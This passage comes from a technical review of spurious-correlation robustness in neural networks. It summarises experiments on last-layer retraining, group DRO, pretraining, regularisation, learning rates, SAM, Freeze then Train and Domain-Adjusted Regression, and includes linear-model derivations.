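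The large gains with biased training data have a different explanation. Uselis and Oh measured the distance between training and test images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images. For minority groups such as blond men, this relative distance was much larger in the last layer than in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same separation on Waterbirds. A probe on an earlier layer avoids much of that problem, whether or not the last layer has lost any information. Uselis and Oh chose the layer using balanced held-out images, so these results still depended on some balanced data.

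Colored MNIST is their clearest example of accuracy lost by using the last layer. With balanced data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet-18 beat the last layer by 16.8 points, although choosing the layer by its test accuracy slightly inflates this gain. In a vision transformer, the gain was only 1.1 points. Attention over positions did not help on Colored MNIST in Chew and Wang's experiments, but using an earlier layer helped a great deal here, at least in the ResNet-18.

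### How much of the damage lies below the head

Most of these experiments fit the new classifier to a small balanced set, so a shortfall can reflect too few examples as well as poor features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, removed that limit. They trained one network on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative, and another on skewed data, where they replaced 127 of every 128 images with versions in which the shortcut matched the label. Alongside the skewed network, they trained a head on top of its lower layers using clean data. This head saw as many clean images as the clean network did, so any error beyond the clean network's came from the layers below it.

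For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights, test error was 2.1% for the clean network and 18.2% for the skewed network. The clean head removed 10.8 points of that 16.1-point rise, or about 67%. The last block of convolutional layers accounted for another 4.6 points, and all earlier layers for less than one. Across four architectures and three datasets (CIFAR-10 with added digits, Waterbirds and CelebA), the head's share was between 67% and 88%. A new head can therefore remove most of the added error even under a nearly perfect shortcut, but some remains however much clean data the head gets, and most of that comes from the last convolutional block.

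This measurement does not show whether the last block discarded the core feature or never developed it. For a pretrained network, comparing it with its starting weights can help answer this. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) varied how reliably each half of the Dominoes images predicted the label, and compared last-layer retraining before and after ERM training. When the core feature was the less reliable of the two, a new last layer did worse on the trained network's features than on the original ImageNet features, so training had weakened a core feature that the network already had.

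## What makes a network's core features good or poor

Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training can weaken a core feature a network already has, so the quality of a network's core features may depend on how it is trained. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues compared many training methods. They used DFR to fit a new head for each network on group-balanced validation data, and took the resulting worst-group accuracy as a measure of the representation's quality. They also fitted heads to predict the shortcut instead of the label, such as the background instead of the bird, to measure how well the shortcut can be decoded.

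Besides Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, they used two datasets whose images look little like ImageNet's. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, grouped by world region. Its training images date from before 2016, and its validation and test images are later. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious feature is the drain that doctors insert to treat it.

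### Group DRO and the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues first compared ERM with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group. They tuned group DRO's settings and stopped its training early, at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | ERM, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
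| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

With the original heads, group DRO beat ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. With new heads, it was 1.2 points behind on Waterbirds and 1.7 ahead on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks by sampling all classes or all groups equally often. With new heads, no method beat ERM by more than two points on any dataset. They conclude that group DRO's advantage comes largely from a better last layer.

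DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks either, except on FMOW, so their original heads already weighted the features about as well as DFR could. FMOW's validation images come from the same later years as its test images, which lets a new head adapt to changes over time, so the gains there come only partly from correcting for neglected regions.

On CivilComments, the DFR head was 3.1 points worse than the group DRO head it replaced. DFR does not always find the best head for a representation, so a difference of two or three points between two networks is weak evidence that one has better features.

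### Ordinary accuracy and feature quality

Izmailov and colleagues then kept training with ERM but varied the network. They trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14. The models ranged from AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012, to large vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a new head rose roughly linearly with mean accuracy on data distributed like the training set. Worst-group accuracy with the original head was less closely related to new-head accuracy. Many of the Waterbirds models scored about 20% on the worst group with their original heads, whatever their mean accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy with its original head, at 51%, but its mean accuracy was 95.45%, against 96.2% for ConvNext XLarge, a large modern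 convolutional network.

Mean accuracy may predict the quality of core features because the shortcut alone can raise accuracy only to a certain level. Most women in CelebA's training set are not blond, so a classifier that used only gender would do best by always predicting "not blond", which is right for 85% of the images. A network with 95% accuracy must also use hair color. On Waterbirds, predicting from the background alone gets 95%, and a network can do better only by recognizing some of the birds that appear on the wrong background.

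The linear fit does not show why some networks were better, because the networks differed in architecture, size and pretraining at the same time. Some of the vision transformers also trained badly with the default settings, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, and a few very poor networks can make a linear fit look stronger than it is among the good ones.

Architecture seemed to matter little. Earlier work had suggested that vision transformers resist shortcuts better than convolutional networks, and reported 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a transformer. ConvNext Large, a convolutional network, reached 88.9% with its original last layer and 97.2% with a new one. Even in one of the strongest networks, the way the original last layer weighted the features lowered accuracy by about eight points.

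Better language models narrowed that gap on MultiNLI. BERT-Base scored 66.1% with its original head and 73.8% with a new one, while the later DeBERTa-Large scored 81.2% and 84.8%.

The X-rays are an exception because the measure doesn't fit them well. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, the dataset has no healthy patients with a drain, so nobody can balance the groups. Networks that use the drain as a shortcut do much worse on X-rays without one, but unlike using the background in Waterbirds, using the drain does not necessarily lower accuracy on other groups. Izmailov and colleagues therefore wanted a head that did well on X-rays without drains, rather than one that ignored the drain. They fitted the new head to all the validation images without balancing and scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.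 They computed AUC separately for sick patients with and without drains, and the lower of the two rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

They take the small gain as a sign that the original head already weighted the features correctly. In that case, the low score comes either from poor features or from the difficulty of seeing a collapsed lung on an X-ray. But the validation set has only 504 sick patients, 204 of them without drains, so the new head may also have had too few examples to learn from.

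### The pretraining objection

In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, most of the useful Waterbirds features came from ImageNet. A good score with a new head may therefore be no evidence that training on biased data teaches the core feature. Nearly all the networks that Izmailov and colleagues compared were also pretrained, on ImageNet or, for language models, on books and Wikipedia. They tested how much the pretrained weights contributed by fitting new heads before training the networks on any of the biased data.

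| Network | Dataset | New head, before training on the dataset | New head, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNext Large | Waterbirds | 94% | 94.3% |
| BERT-Base | MultiNLI | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | MultiNLI | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | MultiNLI | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | MultiNLI | 61.8% | 84.8% |

The ResNet-50 gained less than five points from training on Waterbirds. The true gain may be smaller still, because the same kind of network averaged 91.1% in the comparison with group DRO. Ye and colleagues measured a gain of 1.8 points, though they used two groups instead of four. For ConvNext Large, training on Waterbirds made almost no difference. This version had pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes, many of which are species that appear in Waterbirds. (The 97.2% above belongs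 to a version that had also trained on the standard ImageNet classes.)

The objection is therefore correct for Waterbirds. The benchmark can't show that the biased images taught the network to recognize birds, but it can still show that a network keeps a bird detector through training in which the background matches the label 95% of the time, and that its head then gives the detector too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

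The objection also weakens the comparison with group DRO on this dataset. Both methods started from features that already supported 88%, so they had little room to differ. MultiNLI allows a better comparison, since BERT-Base starts at 37.4% there and reaches 72.6% with ERM and 73.3% with group DRO.

MultiNLI is also better evidence that biased training produces core features. All four language models gained at least 23 points, although part of the gain may come from moving information the models already had. The head reads a single vector for each pair of sentences, and pretraining may have left the relevant information spread over the vectors for individual words. Training on MultiNLI may have moved it into the vector the head reads.

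Pretraining was necessary there too. A BERT-Base trained from random weights on the same 206,000 sentence pairs reached only 45.4% with a new head, where guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. Pretraining on text in many languages gave 72%, nearly as high as pretraining on English. Without pretraining, the network still learned the shortcut from the biased data. A new head could detect negation words with 94.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained model.

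CelebA falls between Waterbirds and MultiNLI in how much training on the dataset helps. A ConvNext XLarge not trained on CelebA reached 88.3%, and the best network trained on it reached 92.2%. Smaller networks gain more. For example, the ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues gained 15 points. On FMOW and the X-rays, training on the dataset improved every network's score, as expected for images so unlike ImageNet's. However, the groups in these two datasets fit the usual picture of a shortcut least well.

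Training on biased data did not always make the shortcut easier to decode from the representation. On CelebA, gender became less decodable in many of the networks, even though gender predicted the label. On MultiNLI, negation words became more decodable in all four language models. There was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or FMOW.

Izmailov and colleagues also varied only the pretraining of a ResNet-50. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet gave the best features. Three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, came close. Networks trained from random weights did badly on Waterbirds and FMOW and less badly on CelebA.

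### Weight decay, training length and augmentation

Most of the usual ways to prevent overfitting had a large effect on the original head and a small effect on the features. One of them is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Among ResNet-50s trained on CelebA with different amounts of weight decay, the one trained with none had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best. After each network was given a new head, it had the highest. FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay clearly improved the features.

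Very strong weight decay does damage them, as a BERT-Base on MultiNLI shows.

| Weight decay | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean accuracy | 82.3% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 63.5% |
| Worst group, original head | 66.1% | 63.2% | 43.0% | 23.4% |
| Worst group, new head | 73.8% | 74.6% | 66.0% | 39.9% |
| Worst group, head predicting the shortcut | 83.6% | 90.1% | 94.4% | 66.0% |

At a weight decay of 3, the core feature was eight points less decodable and the shortcut was eleven points more decodable. Weight decay is meant to keep the network simple, and here it seems to have removed the harder feature first.

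Early stopping follows the same pattern as moderate weight decay. On CelebA, group DRO scored 66.3% when training ran to the end and 90.6% when Izmailov and colleagues stopped it early. With new heads, the two networks scored 90.4% and 91.1%. The original head had come to rely more on the shortcut late in training, but the representation had kept the core feature. With ERM, networks trained for only five epochs (passes through the training data) reached nearly the best score with a new head on every dataset. Longer training did not lower that score, even where it lowered the original head's.

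Later work suggests that training length can matter more than this. On a dataset that varies the size and position of objects, *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that DFR worked best on a network trained for 20 epochs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found long first-stage training critical for AFR, which reweights held-out examples by the network's mistakes, and dropped early stopping only for that method. But AFR depends on the first network's mistakes as well as its features, so longer training could have helped by changing either one.

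Data augmentation alters the training images at random so that the network sees more variety. Izmailov and colleagues compared five policies: no augmentation, random crops and flips, and three stronger ones. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave the best features on every dataset, but networks trained with no augmentation were competitive on all of them except the X-rays.

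The other two policies sometimes made results worse. MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMOW it lowered worst-group accuracy with a new head from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes detailed satellite images too hard to learn from. Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle with grey, lowered the score on Waterbirds. They argue that the rectangle can hide a small bird completely but rarely hides the whole background, which pushes the network to rely on the background.

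The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The cited evidence is that the background was more decodable after Random Erasing than after any other policy. It was 91.8% decodable after Random Erasing and 91.4% with no augmentation, a difference of 0.4 points, and the figure for no augmentation varied by 0.5 points between runs.

### Large learning rates

Izmailov and colleagues used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for ERM on all four image datasets. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues varied it systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They trained most of their networks from random weights, without weight decay and at a learning rate that stayed constant during each run, until the networks classified every training image correctly. They then tested the networks on images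 in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

Several of their datasets have ten classes and a shortcut that predicts the label correctly in 90% or 97.5% of training images. In Double MNIST, for example, the left digit sets the label and a brighter digit on the right is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR is a ten-class version of Dominoes.

| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy over all learning rates | Highest |
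| --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected network | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA, vision transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The effect was large for the deeper networks, almost absent for the fully connected one, and modest on CelebA, where the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. The early steps mattered most. When Barsbey and colleagues started a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 and later cut it to 0.001, the network had gained nearly the full benefit by step 1,000.

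Their explanation starts from the fact that networks usually learn the shortcut first. At that point the network gets the majority images right and the minority images wrong. Large steps make its class scores grow quickly, so it makes both kinds of prediction with more confidence. If k scales the scores, α is the margin by which the correct class wins on majority images, and β is the margin by which it loses on minority images, then for large k

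loss on a majority image ≈ exp(−αk), loss on a minority image ≈ βk

The minority images therefore come to dominate the average loss. With α = β = 1 and minority images making up 2.5% of the training set, their share of the total loss rises from about 10% at k = 1 to about 95% at k = 5. The images on which the shortcut fails then have the most influence on the network's updates, much as they would under group DRO, but without group labels. In support, Barsbey and colleagues show that across learning rates, accuracy closely tracked minority images' peak share of the loss during training.

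Large learning rates might improve the features or only the weights in the head. Barsbey and colleagues argue that they improve the features, because single entries of the representation responded more selectively to one class. On Colored MNIST, their selectivity index for a ResNet-18 ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 across learning rates. But a head can sometimes decode a feature even when no single entry is selective for it. In the earlier Dominoes example, both averaged entries responded to the digit as well as the picture, yet a head could combine them into a perfect truck detector. Refitting the head at each learning rate would have separated the two explanations.

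Much of the gain could come from the last layer, because replacing only that layer recovered most of the lost accuracy in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with colored digits.

Whichever explanation is right, the effect is large enough that a repair method which beats ERM by ten points at one learning rate may not beat ERM at a better one. Other settings could have as large an effect on Colored MNIST, where smaller batches, higher momentum and weight decay each raised the best accuracy to about 90%.

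### Training methods that improve on ERM's features

Izmailov and colleagues left open whether any training method could give the same network much better core features than ERM. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, report a moderate improvement. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) still minimizes the average loss, but it computes each step at a slightly worse set of weights:

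w̃ = w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖
w ← w − η ∇L(w̃)

Here L is the average loss on the current batch of examples, η is the learning rate, and ρ sets how far the method moves uphill before it measures the gradient.

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a small network whose representation has one easy entry and one hard one. Moving uphill on the loss lowers the head's weight most on the entry that agrees best with the labels. Suppose the weights are 2 on the easy entry and 1 on the hard one, and the easy entry agrees with the labels three times as strongly. An uphill move of length 1 changes the weights to about 1.05 and 0.68, so the hard entry's share of the total rises from 33% to 39%. Examples that only the easy feature classifies correctly then have a higher loss, and the layers below take relatively larger steps on the hard feature. Springer and colleagues simulated each of these two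 effects alone in this network, and each improved the hard feature. Together, the two effects matched SAM's result.

They then trained ResNet-18 networks from ImageNet weights with ordinary gradient steps and with SAM, tuned both, and fitted probes on balanced data.

| Probe error | Ordinary training | SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, hair color (core) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA, gender (shortcut) | 20.9% | 15.1% |
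| Waterbirds, bird (core) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds, background (shortcut) | 21.8% | 19.7% |

These are average errors, so they are not directly comparable with worst-group accuracies. The core features improved by two to four points. Each method had four training runs, and the bird errors on Waterbirds had a spread of 2.3 points under ordinary training. SAM also lowered the ordinary test error on both datasets, which fits the linear relationship between mean accuracy and feature quality. The explanation about hard features fits less well, because on Waterbirds the bird was the easier feature to decode and improved more.

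Springer and colleagues found that the shortcut became more decodable along with the core feature, so a representation can improve without excluding the shortcut. *A²* (2026) instead acts on the input image to keep the spurious correlation out of the representation.

Barsbey and colleagues tried a variant of SAM on MNIST-CIFAR, and its best accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for a tuned learning rate. But they tested each network with its original head, and SAM may improve features that the head still ignores.

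Ye and colleagues' method, Freeze then Train, protects features learned in pretraining. It compresses the pretrained representation to fewer entries (a quarter of the final total in their main experiments) and freezes them. A second copy of the network is then trained with ERM to supply the remaining entries, and a new head takes both sets as input.

The benefit of Freeze then Train depended on label noise. Ye and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the Waterbirds labels, refit the head on validation data with equally noisy labels, and measured worst-group accuracy over two groups defined by background. With clean labels, ERM's features scored 95.0% and Freeze then Train's 94.5%. With 10% of labels flipped, the scores were 87.6% and 92.4%. Training on these noisy labels made ERM's features 5.5 points worse than the ImageNet features it started from. On CelebA, the same amount of noise harmed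 ERM's features less, and Freeze then Train was only 0.7 points ahead.

Freeze then Train also beat ERM on three benchmarks without a designated shortcut, where the test images come in a style or from a source the network has not seen, such as sketches instead of photographs. The average gains were 2.3 to 2.8 points after refitting the head on the new kind of image.

Methods that concentrate on the examples the network gets wrong did worse than ERM in the same experiments. Just Train Twice, for example, scored 93.3% on Waterbirds with clean labels and 78.6% with 10% of the labels flipped. When labels are noisy, many of the examples it emphasizes are mislabeled.

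## Linear models in which training finds the core feature but weights it wrongly

In Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, ordinary training slightly improved a network's pretrained features when the labels were clean and damaged them when 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear model with two inputs shows how label noise can have that effect, and how a predictor can include the core feature and still do worse than a guess that ignores the inputs.

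### Least squares with a core input and a shortcut

Let y be the number to predict, x₁ the core input and x₂ the shortcut:

y = x₁ + e_c
x₂ = y + e_s

Here x₁, e_c and e_s are independent and have mean zero. The core noise e_c, with variance C, is the part of y that does not depend on the core input. The spurious noise e_s, with variance S, makes the shortcut an imperfect copy of y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses an example of the same form, a chain from x₁ to y to x₂.

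The error of a linear predictor a x₁ + b x₂ is

y − a x₁ − b x₂ = (1 − a − b) x₁ + (1 − b) e_c − b e_s

The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)² Var(x₁) + (1 − b)² C + b² S

Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term, and minimizing the other two gives

a = S/(C + S), b = C/(C + S)

Least squares therefore weights each input in proportion to the other's noise. The resulting error, CS/(C + S), is lower than the error from using either input alone, so training on enough data gives the core input some weight unless the shortcut is a perfect copy (S = 0).

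When Var(x₁) = 1, C = 1 and S = 0.25, training gives weights of 0.2 on the core input and 0.8 on the shortcut, with a training error of 0.2. If x₂ keeps its variance of 2.25 in later data but no longer depends on y, the error rises to 0.8² + 1 + 0.8² × 2.25 = 3.08. Always guessing the mean of y would give an error of 2. Refitting on such data would give weights of 1 and 0, with an error of 1.

The weights (0.2, 0.8) are the best possible for the training data, and more data from the same source would not change them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the regression on x₁ alone is the only one whose coefficients stay the same when the noise in y changes or something else sets x₂. Averaging over sources in which y is noisy makes the problem worse, because a larger C puts more weight on the shortcut.

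Least squares gives the shortcut weight because the shortcut carries information about e_c that x₁ lacks. If the core input determined y exactly, C would be zero and least squares would give the shortcut no weight, however well it predicted y.

### What a new last layer can recover

In the example so far, the refitted weights apply directly to x₁ and x₂, which a network's last layer never receives. Suppose that the earlier layers consist of a single hidden unit, which outputs h = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. All a new last layer can do is multiply h by a constant. On data where the shortcut is uninformative, h has variance 1.48 and covariance 0.2 with y, so the best constant is about 0.14 and the error is

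2 − 0.2²/1.48 ≈ 1.97

That is barely better than predicting the mean. The core input is part of h, but the last layer cannot increase its weight without also increasing the shortcut's.

Swapping the two noise variances makes the same single unit much less harmful.

| | C = 1, S = 0.25 | C = 0.25, S = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Training error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
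| Error once x₂ is uninformative | 3.08 | 0.38 |
| Same, last layer refitted on h | 1.97 | 0.37 |
| Same, weights refitted on x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always guessing the mean | 2 | 1.25 |

A second hidden unit lets the last layer recover x₁ if it mixes the inputs in different proportions from h. With g = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ alongside h, the last layer can compute 8g − 7h, which is exactly x₁, and the error falls to 1. The last layer can reweight the inputs separately only if the earlier layers keep them distinguishable, and two different mixtures are enough for that. As with the averaged feature maps in Dominoes, recovering the feature this way amplifies noise. Computing 8g − 7h would multiply any independent noise in the two units by about 10.6.

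Adding hidden units doesn't guarantee different mixtures. Write the network as f(x) = xWb, where W holds the first-layer weights and b the last-layer weights. When both layers train together in very small steps, the matrix WᵀW − bbᵀ never changes, a known property that Ye and colleagues use in their proofs. If all the weights start close to zero, this matrix stays close to zero, and every hidden unit must compute nearly the same mixture, up to scale, so a new last layer would gain nothing from having a thousand units instead of one. Larger starting weights, such as those from pretraining, can leave other mixtures in the hidden layer.

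### When core noise exceeds spurious noise

Ye and colleagues analyzed this two-layer network with many inputs. Their core input x₁ is a vector, y = x₁β + e_c, and in training x₂ = yγ + e_s, where β and γ are fixed unit vectors. In the test data x₂ = e_s, so x₂ has a smaller variance than in training, whereas in the example above its variance stayed the same. They train W and b together on the training data, then refit b on unlimited test data. The lowest possible test error is C, because nothing in the test data predicts e_c.

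Training leads to the same weights as before, S/(C + S) along the core direction and C/(C + S) along the spurious one. A new last layer can multiply everything by (C + S)/S. That restores the core weight to 1 and raises the weight on x₂ to C/S. Since x₂ is now noise with variance S, it adds (C/S)² × S = C²/S to the error. The refitted error is therefore at most

C (1 + C/S)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t as the training time t grows. If the core noise is a tenth of the spurious noise, the refitted network is within 10% of the best possible error. Ye and colleagues state this result for C < S.

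For C > S they proved a lower bound. After long training, the refitted error is at least

C (1 + (C/2S) min(1, q))

where q depends on how strongly the hidden layer encodes the core inputs. They conclude that last-layer retraining works only when core noise is the smaller of the two, and that otherwise the error can be C/S times the best possible.

The ratio of the refitted error to the best possible error is limited, because a new last layer could always predict the mean. With one hidden unit and Var(x₁) = 1, the paper's exact formula for the refitted error reduces to C(1 + C/(S + C²)). For C = 1 and S = 0.25, the refitted error is 1.8 and the best possible error is 1, so the ratio is 1.8, while C/S is 4. The ratio comes close to C/S only when both noises are small compared with the signal. With C = 0.01 and S = 0.001, for example, the refitted error is about ten times the best. The error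 does not change suddenly at C = S, where its upper bound is twice the best error.

The results rest on several assumptions:

- The network is linear, the task is to predict a number, the training data is unlimited and the training steps are infinitely small.
- The core signal varies more than the noise does, along every direction that matters for y.
- For the upper bound, the product of the two layers' weights never comes close to zero during training.
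- For the lower bound, the core part of the first layer has full column rank, which means that no two combinations of hidden units respond to the core inputs in the same way.

The negative result depends on the rank assumption, which leaves only one way to rebuild the core signal from the hidden units, and that way also includes the shortcut. Ye and colleagues write that the assumption almost surely holds when there are fewer hidden units than inputs, but the shape of the matrix requires at most as many hidden units as *core* inputs. With one core input and the two units g and h, the assumption fails, and the refitted error is the best possible at any noise level. The lower bound therefore applies only to narrow hidden layers. It is hard to say whether a ResNet-50's 2,048-entry representation counts as narrow, since nobody can count the core inputs in a photograph.

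### Checking the noise condition on images

Ye and colleagues tested the condition most directly on the car-and-truck version of Dominoes. They flipped between 0% and 20% of the photograph labels (core noise) and, separately, of the digit labels (spurious noise), then paired photographs with digits that had the same label after flipping. For each of the 25 combinations of noise levels, they refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 before and after training the network on the data, and scored both versions on correctly labeled test images.

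When core noise was lower than spurious noise, training raised accuracy by 6.7 points. As core noise rose or spurious noise fell, the gain shrank and then became a loss of up to 12 points.

On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 5% of training images, training stopped helping when between 4% and 6% of the labels were wrong, which closely matches the condition. The match is poorer on CelebA. Ye and colleagues removed most of the non-blond women so that gender was misleading in only about 6% of each class, but training still improved the features by half a point with 10% of the labels flipped. The theory doesn't predict that training stops helping when the two noise levels are exactly equal, because its bounds compare the refitted network with the best possible error, while the experiments compare it with the pretrained network.

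A larger mismatch concerns clean datasets such as the original Waterbirds, which Ye and colleagues describe as having no core noise and 5% spurious noise. These noise levels fit the success of last-layer retraining, but a linear model with C = 0 would give the background no weight, leaving retraining nothing to repair. Real networks do rely on the background, probably because a network trained on a few thousand photographs recognizes birds imperfectly, and its mistakes act like core noise even when every label is right. The linear model takes the noise as given, so it cannot explain why one feature is harder for a network to extract than another.

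### Why freezing some features helps

Freeze then Train uses principal component analysis (PCA) to choose which part of the pretrained representation to freeze, then trains the rest. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies most, without using labels.

The two-input example shows why this could work. For C = 1 and S = 0.25, the main direction of variation is u = x₁ + 1.80x₂, and training on the labels gives h = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. Because the proportions differ, a new last layer can recover x₁ by combining the two (1.82u − 4.11h ≈ x₁), which it couldn't do with either alone. These numbers don't meet the requirement that the core signal vary more than the noise, but the mechanism is the same. Ye and colleagues proved that if the method freezes enough PCA features to cover the directions that matter for y, the refitted error approaches the best possible for almost every pair of noise levels.

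In practice the frozen share matters less than having one. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy over the two background groups was as follows:

| Labels flipped | Nothing frozen (ERM) | 25% frozen | 50% frozen | Everything frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

At the highest noise level, the frozen ImageNet features alone did as well as any combination of frozen and trained features, so the method's benefit on Waterbirds came largely from preserving the pretrained features. Training the features mattered more on CelebA. Averaged over the noise levels, frozen features alone scored 92.2% there, ERM 94.2%, and the method with a quarter of its features frozen 94.5%. On Dominoes, the same version averaged 78.1% over the 25 settings, 4.1 points more than ERM, and its largest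 gain was 9 points.

The remedy depends on a pretrained network because PCA on a randomly initialized one finds nothing useful. Ye and colleagues suggest learning features from unlabeled images instead. If this also fails to learn the core feature, they expect the method to do no better than ERM.

### A last layer fitted with data from the unseen domain

Shortly before Kirichenko and colleagues published DFR, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about a different problem. In domain generalization, a network trains on images from several sources, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and must classify images from a domain absent from its training data. Researchers don't designate any feature as the shortcut, and a feature's relation to the class may vary between domains.

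They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze the representation, and fitted a new last layer on images from all domains, including the held-out one. They then tested it on other images from the held-out domain and compared it with a network whose layers were all trained on every domain. If ERM had learned the wrong features, the network with only a new last layer should have performed much worse.

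The cheating head beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15%. It usually came close to the cheating network and sometimes beat it, though it trailed by about five points on a few domains. A cheating head on ImageNet features without fine-tuning did much worse, so the result can't be explained by a linear classifier with 2,048 inputs being able to fit anything. Training on the other domains had taught the network something useful for the unseen one. When Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced the number of features, the pattern held, but the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank.

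They also infer that a small amount of data from the new domain would be enough to retrain the last layer well. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the split they describe gave the cheating head about 80% of the new domain's images.

### Domain-Adjusted Regression

The cheating head shows that good weights exist, but not how to find them without the unseen domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a model of how domains differ and an estimator that suits it. The representation z in domain e comes from hidden variables ε:

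ε = ε₀ + b_e
z = A_e ε
y = 1 if β·ε + η ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Here ε₀ has mean zero, b_e is the domain's mean, the matrix A_e stretches and rotates the hidden variables, and η is noise. The weights β are the same in every domain. The model assumes that the network has already learned good features, meaning that its representation is a linear function of the true variables in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues base this assumption on the cheating experiment, whereas Ye and colleagues derive what training does to the features.

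Suppose y depends on ε₁ + ε₂, and z = (ε₁, ε₂) in one domain and (ε₁, 3ε₂) in another. The right weights are (1, 1) in the first domain and (1, 1/3) in the second, so no single head suits both. A method that looks for features with a constant relation to the label would drop the second entry. Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) instead rescales each domain's features to have the same spread in both domains, so the weights (1, 1) work in both.

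For k classes, DARE finds the weight matrix β̂ that minimizes

Σ_e E_e[ ℓ(β̂ᵀ Σ_e^(−1/2) z, y) ]

subject to softmax(β̂ᵀ Σ_e^(−1/2) μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every training domain e

where μ_e and Σ_e are the mean and covariance of the domain's representations, ℓ is the usual log loss and E_e averages over the domain. Multiplying by Σ_e^(−1/2) gives every feature the same variance and removes correlations between features. The constraint deals with the unknown mean of the test domain. It forces the head to give every class the same probability at each training domain's mean, in the hope that the mean of a new domain will not affect the prediction either. The head therefore discards any direction in which the domain means vary.

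The test domain's covariance is also unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. In the example, that average multiplies the second entry by 2/3. If the test domain stretched ε₂ by a factor of 2, the ideal multiplier would be 1/2, and the head would overweight ε₂ by a third.

On the benchmarks, the guess was usually close to the true adjustment. Its relative squared error was below 10% in 11 of the 12 domains tested and 22% in the last domain of PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings in four styles. Dropping the adjustment or the constraint lowered accuracy.

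### What the guarantee covers

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that DARE has the best possible worst-case performance over a set of allowed test domains. In directions where the training domains already differ, an adversary who knows the head may shift the new domain by any amount that keeps the size of its mean within a bound ρ. In other directions, the adversary may introduce only limited variation. They call this restriction a no-free-lunch necessity, because no method can prepare for a kind of variation that is absent from its training data. They also assume that one of the two rotations inside A_e is the same in every domain, because otherwise the covariance would not be enough to determine how to undo A_e.

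The guaranteed worst-case error, measured in excess of the ideal predictor's, is

(1 + ρ²)(‖β‖² + 2B ‖β_kept‖ ‖β_dropped‖)

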